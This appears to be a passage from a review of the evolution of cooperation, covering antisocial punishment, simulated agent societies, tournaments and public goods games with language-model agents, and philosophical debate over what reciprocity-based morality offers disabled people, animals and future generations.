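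Most early models let only contributors punish, and let them punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction. Their players could contribute, defect or abstain, and could punish any combination of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the results for 100,000 random combinations of costs and benefits.

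| Strategies allowed | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% |
| Only contributors punish, and only defectors | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

With the full set of strategies, each type can fine the type that would otherwise replace it. Contributors can fine defectors, defectors can fine abstainers, and abstainers can fine contributors. The old cycle returns, and everybody also pays for punishment. Cooperation stayed below half for more than 98 per cent of the combinations. It was high only when contributions were very productive and fines were very weak.

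Antisocial punishment is the punishment of players who contribute. In Rand and Nowak's optional game, it came mostly from abstainers, the players who chose not to take part. In the compulsory version, defectors who punished contributors were always the most common type.

Antisocial punishment also occurs among people. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with groups in sixteen places around the world. In some places, people punished high contributors about as much as low ones, which could cancel the benefit of punishment. In others, they punished almost only low contributors. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

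Some punishment of high contributors is revenge by people who were fined earlier, but Rand and Nowak argue that retaliation cannot explain all the differences between societies. They tested their explanation with participants recruited online. People who chose the safe income in an optional game contributed less when they had to take part, and in a second experiment they punished high contributors more. Both results fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler account in which some people dislike group projects and resent those who make them look selfish.

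*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies a similar idea to politics. In its model, the public fails to punish disruptive behaviour and penalises those who do.

### Reputation, coordination and institutions

One reply is that punishers may recover their costs later. In *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, dos Santos and Wedekind (2015) found that cooperation can evolve in sizable groups if players base their decisions on one another's reputation for punishing. A punisher can recover the cost of imposing a fine if defectors then avoid cheating known punishers. This solves the problem by making punishment profitable, so it is no longer strictly altruistic. The solution also requires someone to observe the punishment.

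People may also punish together. In a model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), individuals first signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others do the same. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes how each punisher loses less as more join in. A rare punisher then loses little, because it doesn't take on a group of defectors alone. But defectors can also coordinate. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed all possible strategies and found that coordinated punishment can emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

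Institutions can also let people choose their rules. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants could join a group with sanctions or one without. Many chose the group without sanctions at first, but by the end about 93 per cent had chosen the one with sanctions, where contributions were close to the maximum. Hauert and colleagues saw this as support for voluntary participation, since a person who freely accepts the risk of fines probably doesn't intend to defect.

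These replies all add something to punishment, such as reputation or a choice of group. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* argues more generally that models solve the problem of free-riding on punishers when a mechanism that favours cooperation is already at work. On this view, punishment can strengthen cooperation but does not by itself explain how cooperation began.

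### Tests with language-model agents

Researchers have recently repeated several of these games with language models as players. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake et al., 2025) re-enacted Boyd and Richerson's model with eight agents who split restaurant bills. Ordering the expensive meal counted as defection. The agents included moralists, ordinary punishers, contributors who never punished, and "reluctant cooperators", who defected until someone punished them. After each meal, agents could copy a higher-scoring agent's strategy.

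When the language model set the cost of punishment, reluctant cooperators came to dominate. When the researchers set the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's cost, moralists and ordinary punishers dominated instead. This agrees with the theory, but there were only six runs of ten rounds each. The prompts also specified each agent's strategy, so the experiment tested the effect of the payoffs more than any tendency the models have to punish.

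In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents no such strategies. In their version of Gürerk's experiment, seven agents chose between groups with and without sanctions over fifteen rounds. Agents based on Llama 3.3 almost always chose sanctions and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than people did. Agents based on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose sanctions 28 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens.

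People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward transferred 1 token from the giver to the recipient, leaving the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment destroyed 4 tokens. The successful groups therefore cooperated without relying much on punishment. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the differences between them may not hold for current models.

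A run in *Bias Cascade* (2026) illustrates why punishment costs little once it succeeds. Without punishment, contributions fell from 46 per cent of the maximum to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent and stayed there, even though the agents stopped punishing after the first fines. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave Herrmann et al.'s game to agents from the older Qwen 2.5 family. By contrast, punishment did not increase these agents' cooperation, and those that contributed more also received more punishment.

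How agents use punishment can matter as much as whether they can punish at all. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher as a result, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. It also describes simulations in which Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who tried to stop the cheating.

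Other experiments prevent defection instead of punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports on a marketplace of eighteen agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. This worked better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public record. Such a guarantee leaves no defectors to fine, so no agent bears the cost of punishing them, but someone still has to provide a mediator that the traders can trust.

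## Simulated societies of agents with inherited moral types

Some researchers have simulated small societies whose agents look for food, have children and die. An agent leaves descendants only if it stays alive and healthy long enough to reproduce, whereas in the games described so far, players meet only to play and a formula converts their points into offspring. An agent's children inherit its behaviour, either as rules that can mutate or, in recent work with language models, as a moral type described in a prompt.

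### A society that evolved theft

In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) set out to test the theory that natural selection gave people their moral sense. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 900 cells, where food appeared in about 6 per cent of the cells each round. Agents lost 10 units of health per round, died if their health reached zero, and lived for at most 100 rounds.

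Each agent had five to seven rules, which paired conditions with an action. The conditions might be that the nearest agent is younger than 10 rounds and the agent's own health is below 20. Agents could mate from the age of 18 rounds if they had at least 50 units of health. A child took each part of its rules from either parent at random, and its rules had a 2 per cent chance of mutating.

The rules could call for four actions. Spronck and Berendsen classified these by whether they help or harm the agent and the society.

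| Action | Effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Forage | Collects up to 20 units from nearby food | Social investment |
| Wander | Moves at random and collects any food it lands on | Social investment |
| Steal | Takes 25 units from another agent | Destructive egoism |
| Share | Gives a quarter of the agent's health to another | True altruism |

Each run lasted 20,000 rounds. A society's "moral sense" was the mix of actions that its adults took in the last 5,000. The next table gives the average mix for surviving societies in each version of the experiment, as percentages of all actions. Wandering makes up the rest.

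| Version | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Helpless children, parents with an instinct to share | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Helpless children, no instinct, no stealing | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |
| Agents remember who shared with them or stole from them | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Public reputation based on all past sharing and stealing | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| One gift earns a friendly reputation for life | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
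| One theft earns a hostile reputation for life | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

The basic agents stole about as much as their society could sustain. Theft yields 25 units of health and foraging at most 20, so an agent that sees a healthy victim gains more by stealing than by foraging. But theft only moves health between agents, and every agent loses 10 units a round, so roughly half of all actions must bring in food for the population to survive.

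Spronck and Berendsen then made children too weak to feed themselves, expecting parents to evolve to help them. All twenty societies died out within 150 rounds. Giving parents an instinct to share kept the societies alive but made evolved sharing unnecessary. The table leaves out this instinctive sharing. They next removed both the instinct and the option to steal, and filled the grid with 900 founders. Only 20 of 2,000 runs survived, and in those runs about 15 per cent of actions were sharing, mostly by parents with their children.

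That figure is weaker evidence for the evolution of altruism than it looks. A society could not last to the end of the run unless its parents shared, so the 1 per cent that lasted were bound to contain sharing.

Memory changed little, probably because agents live briefly and move around, so they rarely meet the same neighbour repeatedly. A permanent hostile reputation had a much larger effect. Agents evolved rules for stealing from hostile agents, many of whom then died before they were old enough to mate. Robbing a thief punishes it and gains the punisher 25 units, so this society avoided the problem of finding agents willing to punish at a loss. Its agents stole less than half as much as those in the basic society but were no more generous.

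A permanent friendly reputation led to some sharing, but an agent needed to give only once to earn it and could then steal for the rest of its life. The amount of sharing also varied between runs by more than its average. Spronck and Berendsen concluded that ethical behaviour can evolve in the right circumstances, but admitted that this was harder to achieve than they had expected.

*Evolutionary Cooperation in a Multi-Agent Society* (De Vries and Spronck, 2017) added a way to cooperate. Agents needed equal amounts of food and water but could gather only one at a time. Cooperating carried a small fee, and agents who chose it gathered one or the other and divided the total equally. With a fee of 1 unit, cooperation made up 22 per cent of actions. It replaced some of the solitary foraging, which fell from 54 to 30 per cent of actions, but stealing stayed at 47 per cent.

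Agents cooperated more when their skills differed. Each agent now gathered 50 per cent more of one resource and 50 per cent less of the other, and cooperators gathered the one they were good at. With the same fee, cooperation rose to 58 per cent of actions and stealing fell to 39 per cent. At a fee of 4 units, agents with different skills still cooperated in 38 per cent of actions, compared with 0.2 per cent for identical agents. De Vries and Spronck warned that anyone experimenting with such models must be careful not to build the conclusion into them.

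### Hunter-gatherers run by a language model

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced simple rules with a language model, GPT-5-mini. Their agents remember earlier events, form opinions of one another, make plans and review each plan before acting. A prompt assigns each agent one of four moral types, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that moral concern expands outwards from the self.

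| Type | Whom it helps | Robbing and fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nobody, including its own children | Whenever useful |
| Kin-focused | Its relatives | Allowed against everyone else |
| Reciprocal | Relatives, and others who would help in return | Allowed |
| Universal | Everyone, including selfish agents | Never |

The agents live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers and have health points, which run out unless they eat. Gathering plants is safe but yields little food. Hunting yields more, but the prey fights back, and a reliable kill takes about four hunters. Whoever strikes the final blow receives all the food and decides whether to share it. Agents can also send messages, give away health points, and rob or fight each other.

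A parent loses 10 points when it has a child, and the child starts with only 3, so it usually needs help. Agents live at most 20 steps, and the founders are already 10 steps old when a run begins. A family line therefore needs at least four successive births to last the full 80 steps.

Each run started with eight founders, two of each type, and children always inherited their parent's type. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of communication before each round of hunting and gathering, and they could see each other's types. The other three settings each changed one of these conditions, by halving the food supply, allowing only one round of communication, or hiding the types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had a living member at the end.

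| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline. According to Zhou and colleagues, these agents accepted help from universal agents and spent their own surplus on their families, which eventually grew large enough to manage alone.

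This way of life failed when conditions were harder. In one run with less communication, a kin-focused agent with 15 points had a child, which left the parent with 5. The parent gave the child 2, could not find enough plants to recover, and starved. The child died soon afterwards. Kin-focused agents also tended to wait for a clear signal before joining a hunt, and with only one round of messages they often didn't get one.

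The difference between these settings is the best-supported result in the table. Kin-focused agents survived in six of the eight baseline runs and in none of the eight runs with scarce food or less communication. If the settings made no difference, all six successes would fall in the baseline runs less than 0.5% of the time.

Selfish agents survived in only four of the twenty runs, partly because they had no allies. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed at step 1 that the others eliminate the two selfish agents, which it identified by their visible types. At step 2, one selfish agent began attacking the other, reasoning that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. Both selfish agents were dead by step 15 without leaving any children.

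### The cost of judging others

Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the time and errors involved in moral judgment. Agents live for at most 20 steps, so they have little time to work out whom to trust. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and refused to work with it. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone before helping, and their behaviour was hard to misread, so they quickly gained a good reputation.

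If a reciprocal agent wrongly rejects a cooperative stranger one time in five, two reciprocal agents accept each other in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of their meetings. A reciprocal agent and a universal one cooperate in 80 per cent, and two universal agents always do. The advantage of Gauthier's constrained maximizer also shrinks as it gets worse at recognising its own kind.

Helping everyone is normally dangerous, and the unconditional cooperator came last in Danielson's tournament. It was safer in this society for two reasons. The universal agents' prompt lets them stop collaborating with anyone who has exploited them, so their help is not fully unconditional. Selfish agents also revealed themselves by robbing others, so hiding the agents' types delayed the end of selfish family lines by only about 30 steps.

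The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in four of the eight baseline runs. If hiding the types had no effect, a split at least this favourable to the explanation would occur about 14 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that universal agents led when communication was limited, which they treat as a second case of costly judgment. Their own table contradicts this: reciprocal agents survived in three of the four runs and universal agents in two, and the fourth run ended in extinction. Limited communication is also a poor test of the idea. It gave agents less time to arrange a hunt, but everyone's type was still visible, so they didn't have to guess whom to trust.

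The other half of the claimed pattern is that reciprocal agents lead when judging is easy. But judging was just as easy in the baseline, where reciprocal agents survived in two of eight runs, as often as selfish ones. Only the four runs with hidden types therefore support the claim that the difficulty of judging affects which agents lead.

Counting survivors in this way also gives a type with one sick member at step 80 the same weight as a type with twelve healthy ones. The eighteen runs that avoided extinction ended with an average of 1.9 types still alive, so many had no clear winner. With only two founders of each type, a few failed hunts could remove a type for good.

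Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other language models. Kin-focused agents came out ahead in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. This makes the baseline result more credible but has no bearing on the runs with hidden types.

### What the prompts supply

Zhou and colleagues defined all four moral types in advance, and children inherited them without mutation, so selection could change how common each type was but could not produce new ones. Replicator dynamics have the same limit. Axelrod's genetic algorithm, by contrast, started from random strings and evolved reciprocal strategies. Spronck and Berendsen's agents also started with random rules and mostly evolved ones for stealing.

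Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow their prompts. As a check, they had GPT-5 guess each agent's type from its behaviour, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. They claim only that the success or failure of each type emerges from the simulation.

Even this depends on more than the four descriptions. The instructions tell every agent, whatever its type, that success means having as many living relatives as possible at the end. They also give every agent the same form for recording whether the agent that made a kill shared the food fairly and whether that agent was a free-rider. If three steps pass without sharing, the instructions tell the agent to start planning retaliation. They therefore build in concern about fair shares and the habit of punishing cheats from the first step, which is the kind of design de Vries and Spronck warned about.

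The simulation allows experiments that would be hard to set up in a payoff table, such as changing what agents know about one another while keeping everything else the same. With more runs, it could show which of several existing ways of life lasts longest in a given environment, but not how any of them began.

### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models from Google and OpenAI in iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten well-known strategies, including Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Each tournament began with two copies of each player, 24 in all. After each of the first four phases, players with above-average scores gained copies and weaker ones lost them.

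The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows results for the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round, w, is 0.25. Tit for Tat needs a w of at least 1/2 to resist permanent defection with these payoffs, so in theory defectors should take over. Gemini defected almost every time and ended with two-thirds of the population. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than it had in longer matches and had disappeared by the third phase.

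In a further tournament, these two models and Claude 3 Haiku played against one another, against a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and against a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of moves. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 per cent of the time after being exploited, compared with 9 per cent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini grew to six and Claude to five, while GPT-4o-mini fell to three.

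Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so small differences in the final numbers mean little, but the contrast at 75 per cent is too large to dismiss. The models are also old, and their successors may play quite differently. Selection changed only the number of copies of each model, as it did with Zhou and colleagues' moral types.

It is less clear why the models played as they did. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than repeating what they had read, because the match lengths were uncertain and some opponents were other language models. The models also explained nearly 32,000 moves in writing, and often mentioned how long the match might last. But the prompt stated the usual payoffs, the chance of another round and the goal of scoring as much as possible. One of the best-known results in game theory is that defection is the better choice in short games,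 so a model could have recalled this without working it out.

A prompt's wording can also predetermine the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes a similar tournament, notes that a prompt calling defection a great strategy would probably produce heavily biased data.

### Cooperation learned from human text

Language models learn from text written by people, who cooperate, praise fairness and resent cheats, and that text includes decades of writing about Tit for Tat. Developers then train the models further to be helpful. If agents built on these models cooperate in an evolutionary game, the behaviour may have spread because it scored well, or it may have come from the models' training.

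Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game of indirect reciprocity. The agents took turns giving away part of their resources, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

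Over ten generations, donations rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. The first generation's donations also affected the outcome. The Claude agents became cooperative in three of five runs, where the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs that failed.

Such a rise can occur without selection. Suppose agents give away 50 per cent on average and generosity has no effect on survival. If the model tends to write strategies that give 58 per cent for the newcomers, the next generation will average 54 per cent, and the one after that may give even more. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this in their best runs, where Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors and GPT-4o's were often less generous. They noted that a proper test would compare new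 agents against a fixed population.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with the problem by adding runs without selection. Their experiment was about arithmetic, but the method would also work for cooperation. Twenty agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered multiplication problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their prompts. New agents, with rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt, replaced those that went bankrupt. Nobody told the agents how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt.

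One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (a piece of text) they wrote. The neutral runs had no payments, and agents were replaced at random.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
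| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though it neither penalised wrong answers nor paid extra for them. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, so selecting for short answers made the answers less accurate. Selecting a society's members for one trait can change their behaviour in other, unintended ways.

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection, apparently because Claude tends to add instructions about care and rigour when it rewrites a prompt. The neutral rise was not statistically significant with ten runs per condition, and agents were replaced more often in the neutral runs, which gave Claude more chances to rewrite. Even so, without the neutral runs, Pilgrim and colleagues could not have attributed the higher accuracy in the first market to selection.

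Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Vallinder and Hughes included such a comparison. It would help them separate the effects of selection from the model's existing tendencies during a run, but the first generation would still begin with everything the model had learned from people. Random strings and random rules are a cleaner starting point for studying whether cooperation can arise where there was none.

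## What reciprocity offers those who cannot reciprocate

The helpless children in Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies had nothing to give in return for food, so reciprocity gave their parents no reason to feed them. Severely disabled people, animals and future generations are in a similar position. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued about what a morality based on mutual advantage would offer these groups.

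### The condition for helping an unequal partner

Suppose a partner gives you a benefit b each round, but only while you keep helping in return, which costs you c. As before, w is the chance of another round. If you always help, you expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. If you stop, you still receive b in that round but nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays if

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying through by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to

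wb ≥ c.

Here b is what the partner returns. The condition doesn't include what the partner gains from your help. If you lose 1 point by helping and w is 0.9, the partner must return at least 1.11 points. If b is less than c, no amount of repetition is enough, because w cannot exceed 1. If b is 0, you lose c in every round and get nothing back.

In the next example, one player is much stronger than the other, and w is again 0.9.

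| | Cost to the helper | Benefit to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player helps weak player** | 1 | 10 |
| **Weak player helps strong player** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The weak player has good reason to cooperate, since 0.9 × 10 is far more than the 0.2 points it gives up. But the strong player would give up 1 point for a return of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it does better by refusing. If both had cooperated, they would have gained a combined 9.3 points a round.

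If the strong player can give partial help, reciprocity supports some help. The strong player loses 0.45 points by giving 45 per cent of the full amount, which just meets the condition, and the weak player receives 4.5 points. If the weak player could return only 0.1 points, the strong player would give at most 9 per cent. The amount of help depends on what the weak player can return, regardless of how much it needs.

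A weak player who can do damage is better off. If it can take h points a round from anyone who refuses to help, helping it is worthwhile when wh ≥ c. Force can also work against the weaker side, because being productive doesn't protect people who can't withhold what they produce. If the strong player can seize t points in every round after cooperation ends, the condition becomes w(b − t) ≥ c. A partner who would willingly return 5 points when the strong player gives up 1 to help easily meets the original condition. But if the strong player can seize 4 of those points anyway, cooperation gains it only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than the 1 point it gives up.

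### Repeated games among unequals

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied a repeated public goods game whose players differ in two ways. Each has an endowment e, which is a fixed income per round, and a productivity r, which multiplies whatever that player contributes. The n players divide the pool equally. Full cooperation is possible only if every player with an endowment meets this condition:

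(w/n) × (the sum of r × e for all the other players) ≥ (1 − r/n) × e.

The right-hand side is what a player gains by keeping the endowment for one round. The left-hand side is the player's share of the others' future contributions, which those players would withhold in response.

The table applies the condition to two players, A and B, using the productivities from Hauser and colleagues' experiment.

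| Productivity of A and B | Endowments, A to B | Lowest w that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 5 to 1 | Impossible |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 1 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 3 to 1 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 1 to 3 | Impossible |

When the players are equally productive, unequal endowments only make cooperation harder, but when one is more productive, giving that player the larger endowment helps. The less productive player loses 35 per cent of every unit contributed, compared with 5 per cent for the other, and so has more to gain by defecting. A smaller endowment reduces that gain, and a richer partner has more to withhold in response to defection. But Hauser and colleagues proved that cooperation always becomes impossible if one player's share of the endowment is large enough.

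Their evolutionary simulations gave the same result. Players compared their strategy with random alternatives and tended to switch to those that scored better. Cooperation did not evolve when one player had nearly everything.

Hauser and colleagues also recruited 436 people online to play in pairs for at least twenty rounds. Pairs earned the most when the more productive player had the larger endowment. Most of the richer players in these pairs contributed the same proportion of their income as their partners. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down, and richer players often matched only the amount their partner gave.

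A player with no endowment can still do well in this game. Suppose three players each have a productivity of 2, and two of them have endowments of 0.5 while the third has nothing. The two can sustain full cooperation if w is at least 0.5. Their contributions then double to 2, and all three players receive 0.67. The third player gets this much only because the rules divide the pool equally. If the two contributors could share it between themselves, each would get 1. Reciprocity among contributors can therefore benefit others when the good is something like clean air, but not when contributors can easily keep it for themselves, as they can with medical care.

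### Hume's weak creatures and Gauthier's bargain

Hume (1751), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined creatures who live among people and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could own nothing. This was because he held that justice gets all its authority from its usefulness, and rules that restrain the strong are of no use to them when the weak cannot resist. *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures understand enough to obey and to resent their position, yet neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them.

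Hume said that this was plainly the situation of animals. Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas, he wrote, had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. He also noted that women in many nations could not own property, though he believed their charm usually won them a share of men's rights.

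The political philosopher Brian Barry thought Hume's account explained a great deal about when moral constraints work in practice. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (Barry, 1989), he applied it to the enslavement of defeated enemies, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the human treatment of animals. But Barry denied that the account justified any of this. Similarly, a tournament can explain why evolved strategies exploit weak opponents without showing that anyone should do so.

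Gauthier accepted a similar limit on his own theory. In a chapter of *Morals by Agreement* (1986, reprinted in Farrelly 2004), he wrote that people can all benefit from cooperating only if their abilities are roughly equal or complementary. People benefit from horses, for example, without cooperating with them. When one side is much stronger, it may gain most by coercing the other, and Gauthier's theory gives it no reason not to.

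Gauthier also excluded some people. He wrote that medicine increasingly allows society to transfer benefits to people who lower its average level of well-being, and that these people are "not party to the moral relationships" his theory supports. In a note he exempted old people, who had earned their care through earlier work, and named the care of disabled people as the main problem.

Gauthier's rule against improving one's own position by making someone else's worse does not protect those who cannot reciprocate. The rule applies before any bargaining starts, but only among beings who can hope to cooperate for mutual advantage.

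### Objections from Buchanan, Barry and Nussbaum

In a 1990 article that Farrelly also reprints, the philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguished two versions of the view. Gauthier's version appeals to self-interest, while the other appeals to fairness and holds that people who benefit from a joint enterprise owe something to its other contributors. Buchanan objected that both versions deny any right to social resources to people who can never contribute, even in a rich society. If the view covers all moral rights, as Gauthier's does, painful experiments on such people would not violate their rights.

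Buchanan accepted that, in some voluntary ventures, only contributors have a claim to the product. But people who cannot contribute may still have rights for other reasons. He called theories that allow this "subject-centered" because they base rights on features such as a person's needs rather than the person's power to help or harm others.

His other objection is that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society works. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that relies on written contracts, but might have no significant handicap among hunter-gatherers. The value of b in the derivation above therefore depends partly on other people's choices.

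Suppose a complex economy gives 10 points to each person who can take part and nothing to the one in five who cannot, while a simpler economy gives everyone 8.5. The average is higher in the simpler economy, 8.5 against 8, but four-fifths of the population do better in the complex one. We cannot determine whether it is fair for them to choose the complex economy using a theory that covers only what contributors owe one another, because the choice determines who the contributors are.

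Barry argued that no theory of mutual advantage can include direct duties to animals. A trained dog may follow rules, but it hasn't agreed to follow them in exchange for good treatment. Future generations are an extreme case of the same problem, since they cannot do anything for people who died before they were born. *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* (Barry, 1997) bases duties to future generations on equality instead. Nobody is responsible for when they were born, so it is unjust to leave later people a planet that offers fewer opportunities than it does now.

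Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection to John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls designed his principles for citizens who can cooperate fully. According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that this leaves severely disabled people with charity instead of justice. She also questioned Rawls's emphasis on the capacity for a sense of justice, since some people who cannot form a plan of life or understand abstract principles can still take part in complex forms of reciprocity.

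Lister replied that a demand for reciprocity should apply only to people unwilling to contribute, because refusing to do one's share shows a lack of respect for others, while being unable to do it does not. On this view, severely disabled people can have a full claim to the benefits of cooperation.

Tit for Tat cannot draw that distinction because it responds only to moves, and a partner who cannot cooperate makes the same moves as one who will not. A strategy with more information could tell them apart, but it would still lose c whenever it helped someone who could not return the help. It would also give other players a reason to fake inability. Lister's view therefore needs a moral commitment that does not come from the payoffs. He accepted that his view still excludes animals and people who could never take part in a relationship of mutual respect. Like Hume, he thought duties of humanity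 cover them.

### A reputation for helping the weak

In his book *Strategic Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf replies with a game-theoretic model in which people help those who cannot return the help. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2021) discusses this model. Self-interested people will help the vulnerable if others refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't.

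A simplified calculation shows how this can work. In each round, an able player meets a vulnerable one with probability v, and otherwise meets another able player. When two able players help each other, each loses c and gains b. An able player who helps a vulnerable one also loses c but gains nothing in return. Everyone sees what everyone else does, and an able player who refuses to help any player, able or vulnerable, never receives help again.

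An able player in good standing can expect to gain (1 − v)b − c in each future round. Refusing to help saves c now but loses all of that, so helping pays if

w(1 − v)b ≥ c.

When b is 3, c is 1 and w is 0.9, able players can sustain the practice even if 63 per cent of their meetings are with vulnerable people. So self-interest can sometimes protect people who cannot reciprocate.

The model assumes, however, that everyone already treats a refusal to help the vulnerable as an offence. Able players could instead follow a rule that counts only how they treat one another. Both rules are stable, but if a fifth of able players' meetings are with vulnerable people, they earn 1.6 points a round under this narrower rule, compared with 1.4 under the inclusive one.

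*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes two objections. The first is that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, which a single working model is enough to refute. The second is that any such protection is contingent, and the paper concedes that supporters of mutual advantage cannot guarantee it. Anyone the prevailing rule leaves out has no protection.

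### Trustees who reciprocate on someone's behalf

A parent or guardian can return favours on behalf of someone who cannot. In the earlier example, the strong player would give full help, worth 10 points to the weak player, in exchange for at least 1.11 points a round. If such a trustee can provide that return by giving up 1.2 points, the strong player has a reason to cooperate.

The trustee needs a reason as well. By the same derivation, 0.9 × 10 multiplied by the weight the trustee gives to the weak player's points must be at least 1.2, so the trustee must value those points at 13 per cent or more of its own. A loving parent easily meets this condition. The model assumes such concern, and reciprocity in it offers nothing to orphans or anyone else without a person who cares about them.

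The philosopher David Richards used a similar idea to bring animals into Rawls's theory. The people who choose the principles would know that humans generally feel some sympathy for animals. Barry answered that this sympathy varies greatly across times and places, and that people feel it mainly for pets and animals like them. It would give farm animals little protection. Rawls relied on people's concern for their descendants to protect future generations. That concern may be strong for grandchildren, but it is a weak safeguard for people born three hundred years from now.

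### Not knowing one's future position

A strong player who might become weak has a reason to support helping the weak. Suppose the two players in the earlier example might swap positions after each round, and that cooperation ends for good if either refuses to help. The strong player loses half a point a round by cooperating, but would gain 9.8 points a round from cooperation after a swap. With w at 0.9, a swap probability of about 0.7 per cent per round is enough to make full cooperation worthwhile for the strong player.

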